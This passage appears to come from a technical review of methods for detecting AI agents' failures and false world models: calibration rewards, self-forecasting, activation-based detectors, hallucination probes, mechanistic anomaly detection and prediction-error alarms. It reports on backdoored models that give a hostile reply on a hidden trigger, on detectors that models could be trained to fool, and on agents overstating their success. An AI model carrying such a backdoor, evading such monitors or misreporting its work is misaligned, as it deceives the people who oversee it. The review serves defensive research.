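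Training on right answers alone tends to worsen calibration. In the same experiments, a reward for correctness with no calibration term raised the smaller model's ECE on GPQA from 41.9 to 60.9 points. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that image classifiers and language models were best calibrated fairly early in training. After that, accuracy improved little while overconfidence grew. To prevent this, they keep a frozen copy of the model from the early stage and penalise the final model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities, with a further penalty based on how the copy groups its inputs.

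Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on easy school science questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the ECE was 6.5 points on similar questions, 18.3 on harder science questions and 25.4 on commonsense questions. With their method, the figures were 1.7, 9.3 and 12.5. The method roughly halved the error on the two unfamiliar sets, but the error was still about seven times as high on commonsense questions as on questions like those in training. Calibration on familiar questions was much better than in the work on corrupted pictures seven years earlier, and it still worsened as the questions became less familiar.

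In their image experiments, calibration again improved much more than detection. On one standard image dataset, the method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.4 points to 0.5. The AUROC for detecting images from another dataset rose only from 0.884 to 0.893.

### Agents forecasting their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked three of the leading models of early 2026 to forecast whether an agent's whole run would succeed, using 100 difficult programming tasks. The forecasts came from a second copy of the same model, not from the agent doing the work. This copy could read files but not run code. Before the task it saw only the problem and the existing code, during the task it also saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed change to the program.

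The table gives the average forecast of success, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the task | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
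| Afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Afterwards, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Nearly all the averages are far too high, and most of the AUROCs are close to chance. For all three models, the forecast made before the task separated successes from failures slightly better than the one made afterwards, although the later forecast was based on more information. The differences are not statistically significant with only 100 tasks, but one case suggests how they could arise. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecast before the work began was 45%, and the stated reason was that the exact name of an option in the underlying software was hard to know without looking it up. The forecast rose to 82% after a plausible-looking change appeared, but the change failed. Nobody had checked the option name, and the later forecast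 did not take this into account.

Confidence in the forecasts made during the task fell as the runs went on. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell in 97% of runs. The average drop was 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones, so falling confidence would not have reliably distinguished failing runs from successful ones.

Telling the second copy to look for bugs lowered its forecasts and so improved calibration. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts dropped by about the same amount on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), which did not help tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues got a far lower ECE by rescaling the original forecasts. With the other two models, the drop was larger on failed tasks (18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5). This would be an improvement in detecting failures, but with so few tasks it could be chance.

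### Confidence over the course of a run

Final confidence looks much better in *Last Step Matters*, where the web-searching agents stated their confidence at every step. The last statement had an average AUROC of 0.85 across five models and three sets of research questions. Agreement between eight separate runs did no better on most of the sets, though it took eight times as many runs. The results probably differ from those on the programming tasks partly because a research question lists clues that the agent can check its answer against, whereas a program has to pass tests that the second copy could not run.

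Halfway through a run, confidence predicted failure poorly, as it did on the single benchmark described earlier. No signal, including confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, and none had reached 0.70 even after 90% of the steps. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 43% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while one with an AUROC of 0.60 would catch about 10%.

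The proposed explanation is that agents often switch from one line of search to another. On one benchmark they did so in 87% of runs, 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence stated before a switch is about a plan the agent later abandons, so it is a poor predictor of the outcome. The correlation between confidence and final correctness stayed below 0.15 until the last switch, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps. If the agent's world model is wrong, switching may be the right response to a failed expectation. Low confidence before the switch would then be accurate about the plan, even though it predicted the run's outcome poorly.

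An outside program can use the same signals more systematically. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, reduced the token probabilities from a complete run to 48 summary statistics, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it fluctuated within a step, and its level at the start and end. A logistic regression estimated the probability of success from these statistics. On graduate-level science questions, its ECE was 10.2 points and its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 45.4 points and 0.593 for the agents' verbalised confidence.

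The regression has to learn from runs with known outcomes, and its calibration did not always carry over to a new task. After training on multiple-choice exam questions, it had an ECE of 50.4 points on a much harder set of expert questions, compared with 3.1 for a version trained on that set. The two versions still ranked the runs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644. Anyone who had set an alarm threshold on the exam questions would have had to reset it using labelled runs from the new task.

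Sometimes the confidence scores also became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained the regression on short factual questions and tested it on graduate-level science, its AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.706 when they trained it on the science questions directly. Broader training helped with calibration. A version trained on seven sets of questions had an ECE of 11.8 points on an unseen set of tasks for general assistants, slightly better than the 14.2 points for a version trained on those tasks, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 compared with 0.686).

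### Rewarding honest confidence

The agent itself can also learn to forecast. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, state a confidence c between 0 and 1 at every step. The outcome Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The main part of the training signal was the Brier reward:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose the true chance of success, given everything that has happened so far, is p. Then Y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Multiplying this out and rearranging gives:

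expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's stated confidence c affects only the last term, which is smallest when c equals p, so honest confidence earns the highest average reward. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, stating 0% earns 0.70 and stating 90% earns 0.43. A reward with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. A reward based on the absolute gap, 1 − |c − Y|, would lead the agent to always exaggerate. With the same 30% chance, stating 0% would earn 0.70 on average and stating 30% only 0.58.

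The reward encourages the agent to state its estimated chance of success honestly, but that estimate depends on what the agent can infer from its history. An agent that knows only that a fifth of its runs succeed gets the highest expected reward by stating 20% every time.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs in three text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). After training, the model's confidence at a single step predicted the outcome with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.85, up from near chance. As a control, Hathidara predicted the outcome from only the step number and the length of the model's output.

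| AUROC for eventual success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence with the effect of both removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, the step-number control beat the trained confidence. Step number is informative because successful runs stop while failing ones continue, so a late step probably belongs to a failed run. The last row shows that the trained confidence also carried information that step number did not. Before training, the corresponding figures were between 0.479 and 0.534, which is about chance. The WebShop results look best but rest on only about 20 successful examples.

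The exact form of the reward made little difference to these scores. In a separate comparison on WebShop, the Brier reward gave an AUROC of 0.864 and the absolute gap gave 0.839, a difference within the margin of error. AUROC depends only on how the stated confidences rank, so it can stay high even when they are exaggerated.

### Holding the task and the step fixed

An AUROC computed over all steps mixes several kinds of knowledge. Confidence can be higher because the task is easy, because of where the step falls in the run, or because this attempt is going well. To separate them, Hathidara trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with several attempts at each task, using four variants of the reward.

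Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 41.9 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs.

Step number barely predicts the outcome over the first three steps of each run. The AUROC for those steps rose from 0.689 before training to between 0.737 and 0.790 after it, so the agent had learned something beyond its position in the run. But when Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task, no variant improved significantly. The AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it. The agent had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it tends to fail. By the first step, before any feedback from the environment, it could already rank the tasks to some extent, but it could not yet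 tell a good attempt from a bad one.

The strictest comparison holds both the task and the step number fixed. The untrained agent scored 0.633 on it and the trained agents scored between 0.607 and 0.685, with none of the changes distinguishable from zero. Only about 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, a trained agent improved by 0.07 at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first three steps. The improvement disappeared over the full run, and Hathidara could not establish whether it came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

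This strict comparison is the relevant one for judging whether an agent's confidence can signal that its world model is wrong. If the agent's confidence responds to a folder being read-only, it must be lower at a given step than at the same step of the same task with a writable folder. Knowing that the task is hard does not help the agent tell the two runs apart, because the task is equally hard in both.

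### Hard tasks and false premises

None of these agent studies deliberately changed the agent's environment, so they all measure how well confidence predicts failure from any cause. An agent can fail even though its world model is accurate, or succeed with one that no longer fits reality.

If an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and reports those rates as its confidence, an alarm set to go off below 50% will sound on every hard task, whether or not the agent's world model is wrong. The alarm could instead compare the agent's confidence with its usual level for that task, but this requires earlier runs of the same task under conditions known to be normal.

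Suppose that 95% of the folders the agent meets are writable, that it can do everything else its task requires, and that it always states a 95% chance of success. Like the calibrated agent in the earlier folder example, it gives locked and writable folders the same number, so an alarm based on confidence cannot detect a locked folder before the first attempt to write. Better calibration training cannot fix this. The Brier reward would even reinforce the 95% forecast, because it is the best possible one from what the agent has seen.

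If an agent's confidence drops after a failed write, that would be some evidence that it took the error into account. The drop would not show which belief the agent now doubts, since a hard bug could have the same effect. An agent that understands the problem may also have no reason to become less confident. If it sees that the folder is locked, knows how to restore write access and expects to finish the task, it can still honestly report 95% confidence in success, even though it has noticed the mismatch. Asking about the premise itself, such as how likely the folder is to be writable, would distinguish this agent from one that had noticed nothing.

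## Reading unfamiliarity from a model's activations

Someone with access to a model's weights can record its activations, the thousands of numbers each layer computes for each token, instead of asking the agent how confident it is. If the activations differ from those on familiar inputs, the model may be outside its training conditions.

### Distance from familiar inputs

To build the standard detector, a developer runs the model on a large set of familiar inputs and records the activations at one layer. Text gives one list of numbers per token, so the usual practice is to average over the tokens, which leaves a single vector z for each input. The developer then computes the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

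d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The developer sets the threshold using other familiar inputs that were kept aside. If a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable, the threshold is the score that 5% of these inputs exceed.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, x and y, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes:

d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

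An input at (2, 2) scores 4.2, while an input at (1, −1) scores 20 even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance. On familiar inputs the two activations nearly always rise and fall together, so an input that raises one and lowers the other is very unusual, even if neither value is unusual alone. If familiar activations follow a normal distribution, 5% of familiar inputs score above 6.0 and 1% score above 9.2. With either score as the threshold, the detector accepts (2, 2) and flags (1, −1).

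Accounting for covariance can make a large difference. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of distance to separate 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944.

Averaging over tokens can erase whatever makes a text unusual. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a detector that receives only the averages can't separate them. AP-OOD replaces the plain average of the token vectors z₁, z₂, … with a weighted one:

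z̄ = Σ aₛ zₛ, with aₛ proportional to exp(β wᵀzₛ)

The detector learns a vector w from familiar texts and gives more weight to tokens that align with it. It uses many such vectors and adds up the resulting distances. When β = 0, every token counts equally, and the score can reduce to the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The table gives the detection rate for four other kinds of text at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with the AUROC in brackets.

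| Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis on plain averages | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 8% (0.690) | 87% (0.975) |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 36% (0.864) | 94% (0.985) |
| Reddit posts | 98% (0.986) | 100% (0.999) |
| Casual dialogues | 100% (0.998) | 100% (0.998) |

The plain average was good enough for dialogues, and the new method helped most with news from other publishers, the text most like the training data. Detection was much harder for English-to-French translation. Across eight kinds of unfamiliar text, AP-OOD detected an average of 25% of it from the model's inputs and 30% from its outputs, again with 5% false alarms.

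Hofmann and colleagues note that it is unclear what should count as unfamiliar to a large language model, because its training data are broad, often secret, and spread over several phases of training. An agent's developer could define "familiar" more narrowly, for example as the agent's own past runs, but a detector using that definition would also flag harmless new tasks.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false beliefs

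*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that out-of-distribution detectors don't measure what their users want to know, which is whether an input came from a different distribution. A large distance shows only that the input produces unusual activations, and low confidence in a classifier shows only that several of its labels fit about equally well. An input can also come from a different distribution without producing either sign.

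Training doesn't lead a network to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

They also measured how much a better distance could improve detection. For four larger image models, they trained a linear classifier directly on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. Part of the remaining error came from activations irrelevant to the shift that still counted towards the distance. Keeping only the most useful combinations of activations raised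 the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing them required examples of the shift, and in one model the best choice for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

This is a practical counterpart to the theorem that no detector of single inputs works against every change, and like the theorem, it doesn't show how often detectors fail in practice. A language model has to predict many kinds of text, so it should learn many more distinctions than a classifier with three labels. AP-OOD detected most CNN articles using a model trained only to summarise. However, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and generative training do not remove the mismatch between the two questions.

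The read-only folder is a harder case than the dogs because the input is ordinary. Activations depend only on the model's weights and context, so until the agent checks the folder's permissions or tries to write to it, they are the same whether or not the folder is read-only.

Suppose the agent lists the folder, the listing shows that it has no write permission, and it plans to write there anyway. The evidence is now in the context, but the listing and the plan are each ordinary, and only their combination is odd. A Mahalanobis detector could flag the combination, as it flags the point (1, −1), but only if the network represents the permission and the plan in activations that are normally correlated. After a failed write, the context contains an error message, which is also common text. A detector fitted to varied terminal sessions may not flag the message. A detector fitted only to successful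 runs may flag it, but may equally flag a programming language that the agent has not used before.

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of false statement. The first kind conflicts with something the model represents internally, and this conflict may leave a trace in the activations. With the second kind, the model lacks the information that would expose the error. The paper's detector counts how many directions the activations spread across, and it is meant only for errors that leave a trace. An agent's false belief that an unchecked folder is writable leaves no trace, because the agent has no information that contradicts it.

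### Probes trained on labelled errors

A probe for error starts from examples of right and wrong answers instead of familiar inputs. The developer records the activations h for each answer and fits a small classifier, often a logistic regression:

P(error | h) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts any number to a probability, and the training data determine w and b. In the example with two activations, the probe might flag (2, 2) because answers there tend to be wrong, but not (1, −1), where they are usually right. It therefore predicts error more directly than a distance does, but it needs labels and learns only what separates right from wrong answers in its training data.

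Under controlled conditions, a simple probe can be very good at detecting a language model's hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on three datasets of paired examples. Logistic regression on the models' activations reached an AUROC of 0.952. Almost all of the signal was a shift of the average activations in one direction, and detection fell to chance when the researchers removed that direction.

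Probes can also predict whether an agent's run will fail. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round of a text-based crafting game. In an online shopping task with a different model, the AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. As with stated confidence, a probe can get such scores by detecting hard tasks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer also predict correctness. A fair test therefore needs controls like those in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which compares runs of the same task and compares the probe with a baseline that uses only length and position.

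### Failure away from the training data

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found such a shortcut in ReDeEP, then a leading detector. ReDeEP combines how much a model attends to its source material with how much its later processing changes the prediction. The standard test set, RAGTruth, contains three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. On answers by Llama-2 7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.732 overall, but only 0.636, 0.577 and 0.395 within the separate tasks.

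The overall score was higher because the tasks differ in how often the model hallucinates. The model hallucinated in 86% of data-to-prose answers, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that labels all data-to-prose answers as hallucinations, and no others, had an AUROC of 0.712 without examining the answers. The prompts for that task contain data in a distinctive format, and a linear probe could identify the task perfectly from the activations.

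Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors they had trained or tuned on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2 7B.

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse features of the activations | 0.711 | 0.485 |
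| SAPLMA (a small neural network on activations) | 0.749 | 0.552 |

All five performed close to chance on SQuAD. Transfer between tasks within RAGTruth was little better, with AUROCs for logistic regression between 0.446 and 0.560. The model is small and old, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. But the shortcut comes from the data, and a larger model can represent the task at least as clearly. A probe trained on agent runs with locked folders could likewise learn to recognise the tasks where locked folders happened to occur.

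Some detectors have transferred well. Ganguly and colleagues fitted one to about 40,000 safe English prompts and applied it to harmful text from other fields and in more than 14 languages. Its AUROC was 0.996 on text about code and 0.998 on text about human resources, and it varied by less than 2% between languages. The detector reads the output of separate text encoders, not the activations of the model it protects. The harmful examples came from different collections than the safe ones, so differences in style or source could have contributed to the scores. However, the detector also reduced wrongful refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. In any case, a reader can recognise harmful text from the text alone, but not a false belief about a folder.

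### What activations add to the outputs

A probe can be accurate without providing anything new, because the model's outputs may already contain the same information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states, another name for activations, add to a detector that already uses the outputs. They defined the gain as:

gain = AUROC(outputs and hidden states) − AUROC(outputs alone)

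Two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were tested on two computer security tasks. In the recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. Any number that did not exist counted as an error. The other task was a set of multiple-choice questions.

The output-based detector combined five kinds of evidence: the answer itself, its length and format, its full wording, the prompt, and confidence signals, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Li, Ma and Wang fitted a logistic regression to each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score from the hidden states, keeping the data splits and the other five scores the same.

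| AUROC | Outputs alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On recall, the hidden states score well alone but add almost nothing to the catalogue number. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding them to the catalogue number only rose from 0.002 to 0.004.

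The gain also depends on how good the output-based detector is. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the gain was 0.060 when that detector used only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also used Llama's explanation. Comparing against only the weaker detector would therefore have overstated how much the hidden states add.

On multiple choice, the hidden states alone slightly outperformed all five kinds of output evidence together, and reading them doesn't require repeated samples. They could therefore replace output evidence and save computation, even where combining the two adds little. The experiment tested each probe on the kind of data it was trained on, so it doesn't show whether the gain would hold on new tasks.

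### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag ordinary-looking outputs that a model produced in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally, the predicted picture contains the diamond because the diamond stays in place. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A detector that could tell these reasons apart would expose the theft even if nobody had anticipated the thief's method.

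In ARC's formal version, f(x) is some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond appears. The detector has a set of trusted examples, on which f varies around a mean E[f] for normal reasons. For a new input x*, it must determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] those same reasons explain. A model can process a strange input in its normal way, so this is a separate question from whether x* looks unusual. The full plan requires a precise definition of what it means to explain a model's behaviour. ARC did not yet have one, so experimenters have used simpler substitutes.

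Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. Detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the "correct" names. Johnston and colleagues then tested the detectors on hard questions with names that were not in their training data.

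Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. It did slightly better on questions where both rules give the same answer (0.828 and 0.750), the case mechanistic anomaly detection is designed for. But the detectors may have responded partly to the type of name rather than to the faulty rule. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test that had only one name of each type.

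Results also varied widely by subject. For Llama, the detectors' average score was between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic, but 0.494 on city populations and 0.528 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. Detectors that estimated how internal changes would affect the answer did not consistently outperform those that used activations alone. The group's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported the same result.

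Keenan, Leckie and Erfani got much better results with a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. The loss here measures how improbable the model's original answer becomes. If a new input and a trusted one rely on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. If the average correlation with the trusted inputs is low, they flag the new input.

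They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model to appear only with a certain trigger. One model gave a fixed hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.554, and the new method with 0.982. When the trigger was a conspicuous word, the scores were 0.943 and 1.000. The new method is also harder to fool by training a model to make its activations look normal.

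The hostile reply is easy to spot without a detector, so the language tests are weaker evidence about ordinary-looking outputs than these scores suggest. The method also outperformed rivals on image classifiers, where the backdoor produces an ordinary label. It needs far more computation than calculating a distance does, and it requires a set of examples that people trust were produced in the normal way. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

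A false world model may involve no unusual mechanism. Suppose an agent plans to save a file in /workspace because such folders are usually writable. It reasons the same way whether or not this folder is locked. Mechanistic anomaly detection is better suited to checking an agent's report that the file was saved. Normally, the agent reports this because a directory listing shows the file. If it does so only because tasks usually end with a saved file, it gives the same report for a different reason. None of these experiments tested a case like that.

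### What the agent itself can use

All these detectors monitor the agent from outside, so the agent may never act on what they find. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains probes to identify the faulty step in a failed run from a model's activations, because the model may represent which step went wrong and still give a poor answer when asked.

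A probe can also read activations from a model other than the agent. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs the finished answer through a separate observer model and probes the observer's activations. A correct alarm then shows that the text contained evidence of an error, but not that the model that wrote it had represented the error. Whether a model can report on its own activations is a separate question. To study it, experimenters insert a known concept into the activations and ask the model what it detects.

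When the detector fires, a program could alert the agent by adding a message to its context that asks it to check its assumptions. The agent might then list the folder's permissions before it writes. *Doomed from the Start* instead uses its probes to save computation by stopping runs that will probably fail. A false alarm there can end a run that would have succeeded, while a false alarm that only prompts a check adds one extra command. A detector too unreliable for stopping runs could therefore still be useful for prompting checks.

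## Prediction error as an alarm in simulated robots and games

In some game-playing programs and simulated robots, the world model is a separate network trained to predict the next observation. Experimenters can compare each prediction directly with what the agent then observes, without relying on the agent's stated confidence or activations. In simulation, they can also record exactly when a change they introduced begins, and so measure how long an alarm takes to respond.

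### Predict, observe, compare, flag

DreamerV3 is a widely used agent that learns a world model and then trains its policy, the network that chooses actions, on runs imagined by that model. Developers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running. At each step t it predicts the next 16 observations, and once those steps have passed, a program averages the differences:

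e(t) = (1/16) Σ | predicted o(t+i) − observed o(t+i) |

An alarm goes off when the prediction error e(t) exceeds a threshold. When Domberg and Schildbach raised gravity by 50%, a simulated walker dropped to its knees and the error rose with each later fall. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked and then returned to its earlier level as the quadcopter rebalanced.

They gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and one of their examples shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. A simulated arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. The error peaked at about 1.5 during the pick-up, when nothing was wrong, and fell to 0.4 while the arm held the ball. After they tripled the elbow's gear ratio, the error rose to about 1.0. Any fixed threshold that caught this fault would also have raised a false alarm during the pick-up. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online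 Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) found that a simple threshold was enough, but in its experiments the error of a fully trained model stayed largely flat.

### An inequality instead of a threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, replaced the hand-set threshold with a comparison between the world model's own estimates. They used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, with images as input. Its world model keeps a summary h of the history and describes the current situation with variables z. It can estimate z from h alone, before the current image x arrives, or from h and x together. The KL divergence between these two estimates is the model's surprise, which is large when the image doesn't match what the model predicted from the history.

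Replacing h with an empty history h₀ gives two more estimates, one from the image alone and one from neither source. Zollicoffer and colleagues expect a well-trained model in familiar surroundings to satisfy:

KL( p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h) ) ≤ KL( p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀) ) − KL( p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x) )

The left side is the surprise. The right side is how much closer the model gets to its full estimate using the image alone than using no information. The detector raises an alarm when the left side is larger.

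Suppose an agent has just used the right key on a door, and z records only whether the door is open. The table gives made-up probabilities of "open" under each estimate.

| | Door opens as usual | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| History and image | 99% | 5% |
| History alone | 95% | 95% |
| Image alone | 90% | 10% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Left side (surprise) | 0.025 | 2.65 |
| Right side (limit) | 0.57 | 0.48 |

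The image is about as informative in both cases, so the limit barely changes. The history now points to the wrong answer, so the surprise is over 100 times as large and the inequality reverses. The inequality can also reverse when an image is so unfamiliar that the estimate from the image alone is further from the full estimate than an estimate that uses neither the image nor the history. The limit is then negative, and since the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative, an alarm is certain.

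The inequality depends on training. Early in training, the model violates it on nearly every observation, and the derivation assumes that training has already made the surprise negligible. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that the inequality can fail without any change in the environment, because KL divergence does not obey the rules of an ordinary distance. Its failure rate therefore has to be measured.

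### Results against RIQN

Their main baseline was the recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN, which Danesh and Fern published in 2021. Five networks predict likely values for each feature of the next observation, and a CUSUM on each feature's error raises the alarm. RIQN has two settings that need tuning for each environment.

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal environments, then ran them in altered ones without retraining. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles, a door stopped opening or the movement controls reversed. In four Atari games, the changes included invisible cars and a boxer who lost the use of an arm. In DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies that balance or walk, limbs grew longer, friction increased or the images became noisy.

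In unaltered environments, the inequality's false-alarm rate never exceeded 1%. RIQN's rate averaged 27.5% in DeepMind Control and 30.8% in Atari, and reached 52% in MiniGrid. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not say whether these rates count steps or whole episodes, and false alarms on 1% of steps would add up over a long episode.

The table gives the average delay in steps for some of the changes, with the AUROC of each method's underlying score in brackets. For the inequality, that score is the surprise alone.

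| Change | KL inequality | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: agent moved to a random place | 0.0 (0.99) | 6.3 (0.95) |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.0 (0.99) | 2.9 (0.94) |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 (0.71) | 347.5 (0.51) |
| Seaquest: gravity grows stronger | 45.8 (0.95) | 157.3 (0.39) |
| Walker: much more friction | 5.9 (0.99) | 13.6 (0.72) |
| Cart and pole: slight image noise | 24.1 (0.85) | 3.7 (0.99) |
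| Cart and pole: strongly damped joints | 25.0 (0.77) | 1.7 (0.52) |
| Four-legged robot: strongly damped joints | 112.9 (0.51) | 103.0 (0.49) |

The inequality detected conspicuous changes at once but took dozens of steps to detect some that were visible only in how things moved. RIQN was faster on the cart and pole, though partly because it raised so many false alarms there (68%). With damped joints, its score was barely better than chance, yet it raised an alarm in under two steps. Its quick response to slight image noise looks genuine, since its score separated noisy from normal runs almost perfectly. Neither method's score distinguished the four-legged robot's damped joints from normal ones. The results do not include the share of changes each method detected, which cannot be calculated from the delays.

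In another experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested whether the change itself triggered the alarms. They disabled the goal in a MiniGrid puzzle, so that reaching it no longer ended the task. The detector often flagged the unchanged view back through the open door, which the agent had never needed to look at in training. It was 49% accurate at flagging steps that involved the disabled goal. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised this to 91%. An alarm may therefore mean that the agent has reached an unchanged part of its world that it never learned about.

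The randomness of the policy's choices was also only weakly related to the world model's surprise, so hesitation in the agent's behaviour would have been a poor sign of a mismatch.

### Broken rules and rejected sensors

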